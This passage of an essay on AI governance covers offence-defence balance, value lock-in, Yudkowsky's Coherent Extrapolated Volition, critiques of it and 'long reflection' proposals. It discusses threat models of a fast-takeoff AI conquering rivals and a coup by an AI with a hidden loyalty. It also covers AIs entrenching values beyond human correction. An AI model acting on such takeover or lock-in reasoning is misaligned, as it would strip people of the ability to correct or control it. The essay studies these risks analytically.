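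Physical attacks may be harder to defend against than attacks on software. Defenders can't protect people against a new disease as quickly as they can update a program, and an attacker with a nuclear weapon doesn't need to find a flaw. An aggressor can choose whichever kind of attack works best, so a world with perfect software could still be easy to conquer. Distance, however, may favour defenders. In *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), the philosopher Will MacAskill considered the possibility that star systems will be much easier to defend than to attack, in which case whoever settles one first might keep it indefinitely.

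There are cases between the two Yudkowsky offers, an unstoppable aggressor and an unbreakable hell polis. Suppose there are 52 equally strong powers, and an attacker needs R times the defender's resources to win.

| Value of R | A lone aggressor | A hell polis |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1 | Can defeat its neighbours one at a time | Another power can break in |
| Between 1 and 51 | Can't defeat an equal | The others can break in if enough of them join |
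| Above 51 | Can't defeat an equal | Nobody can break in |

In the middle range, a balance of powers could deal with both dangers, because many powers together can defeat a single one and withstand its attacks. If R is 10, for example, an attacker needs ten times the defender's resources, so ten powers could together break into a hell polis. They would first have to discover what was happening inside, agree to act and accept the losses. The balance would also hold only if the aggressor stayed roughly as strong as the others. If it grew faster, or took over people who had no defences, it might eventually have ten times a neighbour's resources.

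The case for a Sysop is therefore strongest when attack is easy, because someone has to stop aggressors from arising at all, and when defence is nearly perfect, because someone has to prevent hell polises before their defences are in place. An AI Nanny or a verified agreement would likewise have to act earlier if a hidden project could soon make itself impossible to attack.

Hanson's objection also becomes stronger as R rises. Assuming capability translates directly into military strength, a project eight times as capable as its rival could conquer it if R were 3 but not if R were 10. A project 8,000 times as capable could do so in either case, so in a very fast takeoff the first AI might win however good the defences were.

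The danger of a coup depends much less on this balance, because a laboratory head, or an AI with a hidden loyalty, is already inside the defences. After a coup, strong defences would protect whoever had seized power from everyone outside.

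## When protection would preserve a mistake

Strong defences would protect honest founders' mistakes as well as their good values, perhaps for millions of years. Unless the defences could distinguish sound values from mistaken ones, every improvement to them would make a mistake last longer. This is the most serious objection to the project because it applies even if builders solve all the technical problems.

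### The evidence from moral history

Yudkowsky imagined Americans of 1800 seeing the America of 2000. Many would have been appalled that federal law forced every state to treat black people as people. Abolitionists would have welcomed the end of slavery, but he thought most would have recoiled from interracial marriage, and some might then have doubted abolition itself. He was certain that something about even a good future would horrify people today. He suggested that later generations might condemn present customs such as keeping chimpanzees in cages and sending children to school.

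Founders can also leave out a value that nobody has thought of yet. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) gives the example of an AI built in 2026 that undervalues digital minds that can feel. If people recognise by 2050 that such minds matter, the AI may be too entrenched to change.

This history is good evidence that confident people can be wrong about morality, since when two generations contradict each other, at least one is mistaken. That is a reason to doubt present values too. But the history is weaker evidence that later values are better, because people judge past changes by the values those changes produced. An AI with the values of 1800 would see the same two centuries as a decline. Some changes, such as Germany's turn to Nazism, were also terrible by almost any standard.

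Even modest doubt about each of an AI's values can make it likely that at least one is wrong. If founders give an AI ten values, each with an independent 90 per cent chance of being right, the chance that all ten are right is only 35 per cent. Yudkowsky expected a higher error rate, writing that if he set down ten inalienable rights, he would get at least three wrong.

### Three things to protect

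Builders could protect particular values, a procedure for revising values, or just people's ability to choose later. The builders' choice determines which changes count as corruption and which count as legitimate.

| What the builders protect | What counts as corruption | What counts as legitimate change |
|---|---|---|
| Particular values | Any change in the values themselves | Better ways of achieving them |
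| A revision procedure | A change that bypasses the procedure or relies on falsified evidence | Any result of following the procedure properly |
| People's ability to choose | Deceiving people, deciding for them or destroying their options | Whatever people decide, as long as they can still reverse it |

Suppose the founders tell an AI that only human interests count. After a century of reflection, it concludes that chimpanzees' interests count too. Its memory is undamaged, and it can explain its reasons.

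Suppose an AI concludes that chimpanzees should not be kept in cages. If its builders chose to protect particular values, the AI should treat this conclusion as a sign of corruption and reload its original goals, however good its argument was. The chimpanzees would then stay in their cages. But the same defence would be very welcome if the AI had instead concluded that it should kill people.

If the builders chose to protect a procedure for changing the AI's values, investigators would ask how the AI reached its conclusion. The procedure might require the AI to correct its factual errors, answer the best opposing arguments and get the same result from several separately trained AIs. If it did all this, its values would change to match the conclusion, however shocking. The conclusion wouldn't count if campaigners had secretly filtered what the AI read, even if it happened to be right.

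If the builders chose to protect people's ability to choose, the AI reports its conclusion and people decide. It may argue but not manipulate. If they refuse to free the chimpanzees, it accepts their decision. But it might have to stop them from killing the last chimpanzees, because people could not reverse that choice later. The builders also have to decide who may choose, and a rule that gives chimpanzees no vote already favours one answer.

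The choice between these defences depends partly on whether a mistake is more likely in the founding value or in the AI's reflection. Suppose reflection leads the AI to reject a mistaken value 80 per cent of the time and a sound one 10 per cent of the time. If the founders had a 20 per cent chance of being wrong about animals and the AI rejects their value, the chance that they were wrong rises to 67 per cent. If they had a 1 per cent chance of being wrong about killing people, it rises to only 7 per cent, so the AI has probably made the mistake.

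This is a reason to fix a few values firmly and leave the rest open. But the starting probabilities come from the founders. A slaveholder who thought there was a 1 per cent chance that slavery was wrong would have dismissed the AI's objection by the same calculation.

### Coherent Extrapolated Volition

Yudkowsky's 2004 proposal, Coherent Extrapolated Volition (CEV), protects a procedure. He introduced it with the example of Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A, not knowing that the diamond is in box B. Yudkowsky calls box A Fred's decision and box B his volition.

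To extrapolate someone's volition, the AI would use a detailed model of that person's mind to predict what they would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more like the person they wished to be, and had "grown up farther together" with everyone else. For example, Fred might decide to murder Steve and say he is protecting other people. The AI would not count the murder as part of Fred's volition if it found that his real motive was hatred, that he believed hatred never justifies killing, and that with less hatred he would be horrified by the plan.

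The prediction may be unreliable in three ways. Spread means that a person's future wishes are hard to predict. Muddle means that those wishes contradict each other. Distance is how hard it would be to explain the predicted wish to the person as they are now.

The AI would then look for coherence, meaning strong agreement among many people's extrapolated wishes and no strong opposition. A clear and strong preference held by 10 per cent of people might outweigh a weak and muddled one held by 60 per cent. Yudkowsky hoped that better knowledge would settle many disputes. He also expected hatreds to cancel out, because enemies want opposite things, while goodwill towards everyone would add up. If humanity's wishes still didn't cohere, the AI should stop visibly and safely instead of forcing an answer.

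He wanted distant predictions to work better as warnings than as instructions. If people's far-future selves would probably value cheesecake enormously, for reasons nobody can now understand, that would be a poor reason to fill everyone's life with cheesecake, but it might be a good reason to stop people from destroying existing cheesecakes.

CEV needs what Yudkowsky called an abstract invariant, something that stays the same while the AI rewrites itself. The invariant is roughly the question of what humanity would want the AI to be. The answer might be to change the AI's values, replace the method of extrapolation or shut the AI down. Yudkowsky therefore called CEV an "initial dynamic", which only has to work well enough to find something better. But until it does, the AI has to keep trying to answer the right question, so CEV depends on the defences against drift and tampering.

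#### Keeping the programmers from deciding

Yudkowsky didn't want programmers to have more say over the future than anyone else. As a test, he asked what advice he would give to al-Qaeda programmers building a superintelligence who sincerely feared making a mistake. Telling them to adopt his values would be useless, since they would tell him to adopt theirs. He thought both sides could accept the advice to extrapolate beyond their present opinions and to include all of humanity.

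The programmers could still refuse to go ahead, but he ruled out letting them steer the outcome. They might appoint a Last Judge to look at the predicted outcome and answer only yes or no. If the answer was no, they could try another design, but he suggested a limit of about three designs in total. Choosing one of three gives the programmers about 1.6 bits of influence over the future (the base-2 logarithm of 3), while choosing one of sixteen gives them 4 bits.

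This restraint carries a serious risk. Yudkowsky considered the possibility that 80 per cent of humanity would remain selfish even after extrapolation. They might exclude the other 20 per cent, or let anyone with a computer create minds and torture them. He refused to ban such results in the initial design because that would impose the programmers' own morality, and relied on the Last Judge to prevent the worst. The design thus gives up some protection against an evil majority to avoid making the programmers' mistakes permanent.

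### Predicted wishes and real decisions

Hibbard's main alternative was a continuing relationship between people and the AI. In his 2005 critique, he objected to computing a "final" volition in advance and using it as the AI's value. He thought history had no final state, and that a theory of safe AI shouldn't depend on one. He also doubted that the prediction would converge, however powerful the computer, partly because the laws of physics aren't settled. If CEV failed and shut down safely, someone else could still build a superintelligence by another method.

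The complaint about a final state is only partly fair. Yudkowsky described CEV as a breathing space for humanity, and expected people's direct votes to take over as they became wiser. But he also expected a moment when the programmers would set the AI irrevocably in motion, which is hard to reconcile with Hibbard's idea of a continuing relationship. The doubt about convergence is more damaging, and it doesn't depend on physics, because people could agree on every fact and still want different things.

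Hibbard also argued from Gödel's theorem that an AI with a provable invariant would be less capable than people. He relied on Roger Penrose's claim that any machine built on a consistent formal system must be less capable than people. Penrose's claim is widely disputed, and the Löbian obstacle is a stronger reason to expect trouble with proofs of invariants.

Another objection would remain even if the predictions were accurate. In *How long is the long reflection?*, an essay in Forethought's *ForeWord* (2026), Stefan Torges distinguished between learning and becoming. An AI can speed up learning by discovering facts and explaining them. But telling a woman that she would come to value a particular crystalline structure after enough reflection doesn't make her value it now. Her values would change only if she went through the reflection herself. She could let the AI decide for her, but she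 would first have to choose which predicted self should have authority over her.

Torges expected that people would find the selves they might become after thousands of years of reflection extremely alien. Yudkowsky's caution about relying on such distant selves partly answers this, because they would mostly issue warnings. A version of CEV that kept to emergencies and near-term wishes would be easier to defend, but it would leave people to settle most moral questions themselves.

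### Lock-in and the long reflection

Lock-in can begin before anything looks permanent. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman defined it as a sharp fall in uncertainty about how some feature of the world will turn out in the long run. Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), by Will MacAskill, adopts this definition and describes how a short hold on power could become an indefinite one. A government might secure power for 10 years, use that time to secure the next 20, and then use those to secure another 40. If its chance of losing power is 10 per cent in the first period and halves in each later one, it has about an 81 per cent chance of never losing power.

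AI could also remove some of the causes of past moral change. Values have changed partly because leaders die and parents can't determine what their children will value, but digital minds needn't die, and their designers could choose their values. A government could have an AI enforce a constitution, with the AI's original version supervising later ones. MacAskill compared this to summoning the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton to interpret the US Constitution.

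People who try to prevent bad lock-in also face the question of what gives them the authority to do so. *On What we Owe the Future, Part 3* (2022) accuses MacAskill and his movement of claiming to legislate for humanity without its consent. This criticism is strongest against anyone who would lock in particular values. But as Yudkowsky admitted, handing decisions to humanity is also a decision somebody makes for everyone.

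MacAskill and the philosopher Toby Ord have promoted a "long reflection", a stable period in which humanity is safe from catastrophe and works out what a good future would be. Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026) generalises this to a "viatopia", an intermediate state of society that is on track for a near-best future, even if nobody yet knows what that future is. Its possible features include material abundance, a low risk of catastrophe, good public debate and a wide range of futures still open. MacAskill contrasted this with designing a utopia, since many past visions of utopia now look like nightmares.

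A viatopia needs protection too, because one of the features on his list is enough stability that nobody can easily overturn the others. An AI guarding one would leave open how people should finally live, but would firmly defend the conditions they need to choose.

Hanson (2021), in *‘Long reflection’ is crazy bad idea*, attacked the proposal, which supporters had suggested could last from centuries to a million years. He argued that many small, correlated choices add up within decades to changes that are too hard to reverse. He concluded, in passages reproduced in *Robin Hanson on the Long Reflection*, that preventing such change for centuries would take far more intrusive global coordination than preventing a nuclear war or a pandemic. A ban only on settling other stars would need less control than a ban on all irreversible social change, but it would keep fewer options open.

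A shorter reflection would need less control, but Torges argued that people could finish it in months only by handing almost all of the reflection to AI.

### The cost of leaving values open

Values that nobody protects may lose to competitors even if everyone would endorse them on reflection. Suppose two groups start with equal resources. One spends part of its income on caring for people who can't work, and grows by 2 per cent a year. The other reinvests the same part of its income and grows by 3 per cent. The caring group's share of total resources falls from half to about 27 per cent after a century, and to less than 1 per cent after 500 years. A long reflection lasting 10,000 years would therefore need some limit on competition, or the winners might decide the result before the debate ended.

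*Moral AI and the Erosion of Its Own Demand* (2026) describes a subtler loss in a mathematical model. A moral AI restricts what its user can do, which makes the user's promise to cooperate believable. People who cooperate only when they trust others then start cooperating. But selfish people gain more from the arrangement, so over time their share of the population grows and use of the moral AI falls towards zero. Cooperation can last if people can refuse to deal with each other, although some outcomes in the model still favour the selfish. The result is theoretical and assumes that preferences spread when they bring material success.

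People's free choices can also preserve a bad society. *Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws* (2026) argues that distrust and favouritism can be sensible responses to corrupt institutions but also help sustain them. An AI that serves everyone's present preferences would strengthen the habits that people most need to escape. Protecting only people's ability to choose would not help if those habits shape every choice.

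These costs explain why locking in values can look responsible. MacAskill asked whether people would want to risk a fascist regime someday taking over their society. He added that a fascist could use the same reasoning against liberal democracy. The argument for lock-in therefore works equally well for people with good and bad values, and gives both a motive to act first.

### Protecting the rule for changing the rules

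A protected procedure for revising values may contain a mistake. Builders could add a second procedure for revising the first, but that one may be wrong too, as may any further procedure added to correct it. If they let the procedure revise itself, it needs a sound starting point. MacAskill's example of a self-protecting preference is wanting to obey a religious teacher and wanting to keep this preference. Someone with this preference would approve of it whether or not the teacher was wise.

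Yudkowsky proposed starting from people's present judgement and avoiding steps that are hard to reverse. He first wanted CEV to balance competing wishes in something like a political compromise. He removed this rule from the initial design after noticing that people might never get rid of it if they had to compromise over how to do so. For a similar reason, he rejected an initial design that gave each person a separate wish, since people could later create such a system by collective decision but could not combine their separate wishes to undo it.

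Yudkowsky still guessed that CEV's successor would contain a permanent Bill of Rights, binding even if humanity changed its mind. He would accept this lock-in if humanity's extrapolated volition chose it, but not if the programmers did. Extrapolated volition is a better basis for the decision than the programmers' judgment, but it could still be wrong.

Constitutions can also protect mistakes. Under Article V of the US Constitution, an amendment normally needs two-thirds of each house of Congress and three-quarters of the states. Article V applies to itself, so Americans can amend the rule for making amendments. But it also banned any amendment before 1808 that would let Congress stop the import of slaves. This protected a moral mistake for about 20 years, and Congress banned the imports from the first day it could. In 1861 Congress approved the Corwin Amendment, which would have permanently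 barred any amendment letting Congress abolish slavery in the states, but too few states ratified it.

Germany's Basic Law of 1949 uses permanent protection for a better purpose. Article 79 forbids amendments that would affect principles including human dignity and democracy. It doesn't list itself among the protected provisions, so lawyers have debated whether parliament could repeal the ban and then change what it protected. The prevailing view is that it can't. Opponents can remove such a ban in two steps unless it also covers itself, in which case no amendment can correct it.

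People have sometimes corrected mistakes by going outside the rules. The Articles of Confederation, the first US constitution, required every state legislature to approve a change. The present Constitution instead provided that it would take effect once conventions in nine of the thirteen states had ratified it. An AI that perfectly enforced the Articles would have prevented this. Builders could keep a similar option open by letting people override the AI, but this would bring the risks of strict deference.

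Protections that expire are a compromise. Suppose each value lapses after 20 years unless people renew it. A mistaken value with an 80 per cent chance of renewal each time would almost certainly lapse within 1,000 years. But a sound value with a 95 per cent chance each time would have only about an 8 per cent chance of surviving all 50 renewals. To raise that to 95 per cent, each renewal would need a 99.9 per cent chance. People could restore a sound value after it lapsed, unless whoever gained power in the meantime had made their own values permanent.
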